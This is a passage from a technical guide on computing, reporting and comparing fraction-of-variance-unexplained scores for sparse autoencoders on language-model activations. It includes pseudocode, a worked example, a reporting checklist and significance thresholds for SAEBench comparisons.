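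When a single direction holds most of the variance, it also helps to convert the FVU with the earlier formula, FVU/(1 − w), where w is the first principal component's share of the variance. This gives an upper limit on the FVU outside that component. The limit was within 0.2% of the true value for the standard SAEs that Delisle and Tan trained, but it would be far too high for an SAE that reconstructs the first component badly.

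### Computing the pooled centred FVU in one pass

The program below reads each batch once and keeps only running sums. It also returns m and the residual-variance FVU with almost no extra computation.

```
c = mean of the first batch, after exclusions, in 64-bit precision
n = 0;  A1 = zero vector;  A2 = 0;  E1 = zero vector;  E2 = 0

for each batch of activations X and reconstructions X_hat:
    remove excluded tokens from X and X_hat
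    convert X and X_hat to 64-bit precision
    Y = X - c
    E = X - X_hat
    n  = n  + number of tokens in the batch
    A1 = A1 + sum of Y over tokens
    A2 = A2 + sum of the squares of all entries of Y
    E1 = E1 + sum of E over tokens
    E2 = E2 + sum of the squares of all entries of E

MSE = E2 / n
V   = A2 / n - |A1 / n|^2
mu  = c + A1 / n
m   = |mu|^2 / (|mu|^2 + V)

FVU          = MSE / V
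FVU_residual = (MSE - |E1 / n|^2) / V
```

In exact arithmetic, any fixed vector c gives the same result, but one near the mean avoids the rounding problem with large offsets. The vector must stay the same for every batch, because sums computed with different vectors can't be added together. If several machines share the work, they can use the same c and add up their sums at the end.

If the first batch contains tokens 1 and 4, c is (6, 3). The final sums are n = 4, A1 = (−8, 0) and A2 = 66, so V = 66/4 − 4 = 12.5. With E2 = 10, the MSE is 10/4 = 2.5 and the FVU is 2.5/12.5 = 0.20. Adding 10,000 to the first coordinate of every activation and reconstruction is a good test of precision, because the FVU should stay at 0.20.

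A program that updates a running mean instead of a sum has to divide each update by the number of tokens processed so far. If it divides by the number of the current batch, the computed mean of the four tokens in the order 1, 4, 2, 3 is (2, 2.75), and Dictionary A's FVE comes out as 0.85.

### What a paper should report

A reader can check or convert a figure if the paper gives the following.

| Item | Reason |
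|---|---|
| The formula, including the point of division | The same reconstructions can score anywhere from 0.375 to 0.933 on the four tokens |
| The source of the mean | Batch, evaluation and training means give different denominators |
| Excluded tokens and context length | A few extreme tokens can hold most of the variance |
| Data set, split, number of tokens and number of texts | SAEs do better on familiar text, and tokens from one text are not independent |
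| m | It converts between centred and uncentred scores |
| Raw MSE, with its units | It lets others divide by a denominator of their choice |
| Total variance | It does not depend on the SAE, so two papers on the same activations should agree on it |
| Code version, with the versions of its dependencies | Libraries change their formulas and defaults |

The total variance, V, is especially useful when two papers report different FVUs for the same model and layer. If their values of V also differ, the activations, tokens or scaling must differ, because V doesn't depend on the SAE. If the values of V match, the difference in FVU comes from the reconstruction errors or the formula.

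Most of this takes little space to report. Delisle and Tan give the formula and the source of the mean in one sentence. Grandien and colleagues give their formula in a footnote, so readers can see that it is unusual. They also state that they scored the SAEs on the validation split of CC3M, a collection of captioned images.

Li reports the FVU on 65,536 activations during training and on 1,048,576 afterwards. Li also gives the factor by which the activations were scaled, which is 12.424 at layer 3. Multiplying an MSE on the scaled activations by the square of that factor, about 154, converts it back to the units of the language model's original activations.

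Dependencies belong on the list because they can change what a program reads from the model. Chanin had to patch one SAEBench evaluation because a newer version of the transformers library returned a layer's output in a different form. That change crashed the program, but one that altered the numbers without raising an error would be harder to find.

The FVU is the better figure to report when an SAE explains nearly all of the variance. FVEs of 0.9996 and 0.9990 both round to 1.00, although the second leaves 2.5 times as much variance unexplained. Reporting the FVU to two significant digits preserves the difference. In models with massive activations, the FVU outside the first principal component should accompany the total FVU. Delisle and Tan found that it was about 2.1 times the total even in Gemma Scope 2.

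### Rescoring the baselines

A new SAE should be compared with baselines scored by the same code on the same tokens. This removes most problems with the formula and takes little time. According to SAEBench's PyPI page, the core evaluation takes 9 minutes for an SAE with 16,000 latents on Gemma-2-2B, using a single consumer graphics card. The baseline collection has six sparsity levels for each design, so rescoring one design at this width takes about an hour. The full suite takes 115 minutes per SAE, plus almost three hours of setup. The page also recommends keeping the batch size constant for all SAEs, because some evaluations give slightly different results when it varies.

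Karvonen and colleagues recommend training new SAEs at several sparsities, with L0 between 20 and 200, alongside directly comparable baselines. Variance explained can then be plotted against L0 and the whole curves compared. If one SAE were scored only at an L0 of 60 and another only at 75, the difference between their scores would reflect both the design and the extra active latents.

Anyone who still wants to use saved baseline scores should first rescore at least one of the saved SAEs. If the new score matches the old one, the other saved scores are probably usable. Chanin ran this check on several other SAEBench metrics, and eight of nine scores were within 0.012 of the published ones.

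### How large a difference has to be

Even when two SAEs are scored with the same formula, a small difference between them may be noise. Chanin's audit measured several kinds of noise in SAEBench, and the reconstruction scores did well. Its first experiment followed four quite different SAEs through training and divided the spread between them by the random variation from one checkpoint to the next. This ratio was 14.2 for explained variance and at most 6.6 for any metric that doesn't measure reconstruction. It was 1.8 for automated interpretability, in which language models describe latents and test the descriptions.

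The ratio for MSE was also 14.2. On a fixed sample, the ratio for a pooled FVE must match it, because pooled FVE is a linear function of MSE. A per-token FVE roughly proportional to the pooled one would give nearly the same ratio, so we can't tell from the match which formula the code used.

In a second, harder experiment, Chanin trained four similar variants of a Matryoshka SAE, a design in which the first latents must also reconstruct the activation on their own. He trained each variant with three random seeds. Differences between variants accounted for 39% of the variation in explained variance, and differences between seeds for less than 1%. The remaining 61% came from changes during training, which include real improvement as well as jitter. All three seeds ranked the four variants in the same order.

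These results show that one training run per design is often enough to rank SAEs by explained variance, but they don't provide an error bar for a published score. Chanin also reran six SAEBench evaluations with five random seeds on a fixed SAE, but explained variance was not among them. The main source of noise in explained variance is probably the choice of text.

Chanin's threshold for the other metrics can be adapted. Score one SAE on five separate samples of texts and let s be the standard deviation of the five scores. Two SAEs, each scored once on its own sample, then differ at the 95% level if the gap exceeds

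2.776 · √2 · s ≈ 3.93 s

The factor 2.776 comes from the t-distribution and accounts for the uncertainty in estimating s from only five scores. With s = 0.002, the gap must exceed about 0.008. Averaging several samples for each SAE lowers the threshold, but by less than Chanin states. With three samples each, the audit's formula gives a threshold of 2.27 s, while the text gives roughly 1.6 s.

Scoring both SAEs on the same texts makes the test more sensitive, because an unusually easy sample raises both scores. If s_d is the standard deviation of the five differences between the two SAEs, one per sample, the average difference is significant when it exceeds 2.776 · s_d/√5, or about 1.24 s_d. The gain in sensitivity can be large, since FVUs in Li's layer 3 results varied far more between samples than between runs.

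### Comparisons when the formula is unknown

Some comparisons hold even when the formula is unknown. The safest is between two SAEs of similar design that the same code scored on the same sample of activations from one layer. If one SAE has a smaller error in every coordinate of every token, it ranks higher under the pooled, uncentred, per-token and per-dimension formulas. Real SAEs are never that uniform, but a large gap between two SAEs that differ only in width or sparsity is unlikely to reverse under a different formula.

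The ranking is much less reliable if one SAE was trained on raw activations and the other on normalized ones, or if the scores come from different layers or models, even when the same program computed all the scores.

If two papers may have used different baselines, a reader can calculate how much of the gap between their scores this could explain. Suppose the first paper reports an FVE of 0.90 and the second 0.85 for the same layer and text, and only the first might be uncentred. The FVUs are 0.10 and 0.15. Centring would raise the first FVU to 0.10/(1 − m), so the first SAE would still score better if m is below one third. This would be true on layers 3 and 4 of Pythia-70M, where m was 0.22 and 0.30. If the first score might be per-token, a similar calculation is possible only if the spread of the ratios and of the distances is known.

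A negative score means that the SAE does worse than the mean, whether the FVE is centred or uncentred, because a negative uncentred FVE implies a negative centred one. A positive score is weaker evidence, because an SAE whose latents never activate can also score above zero if the FVE is uncentred or per-token.
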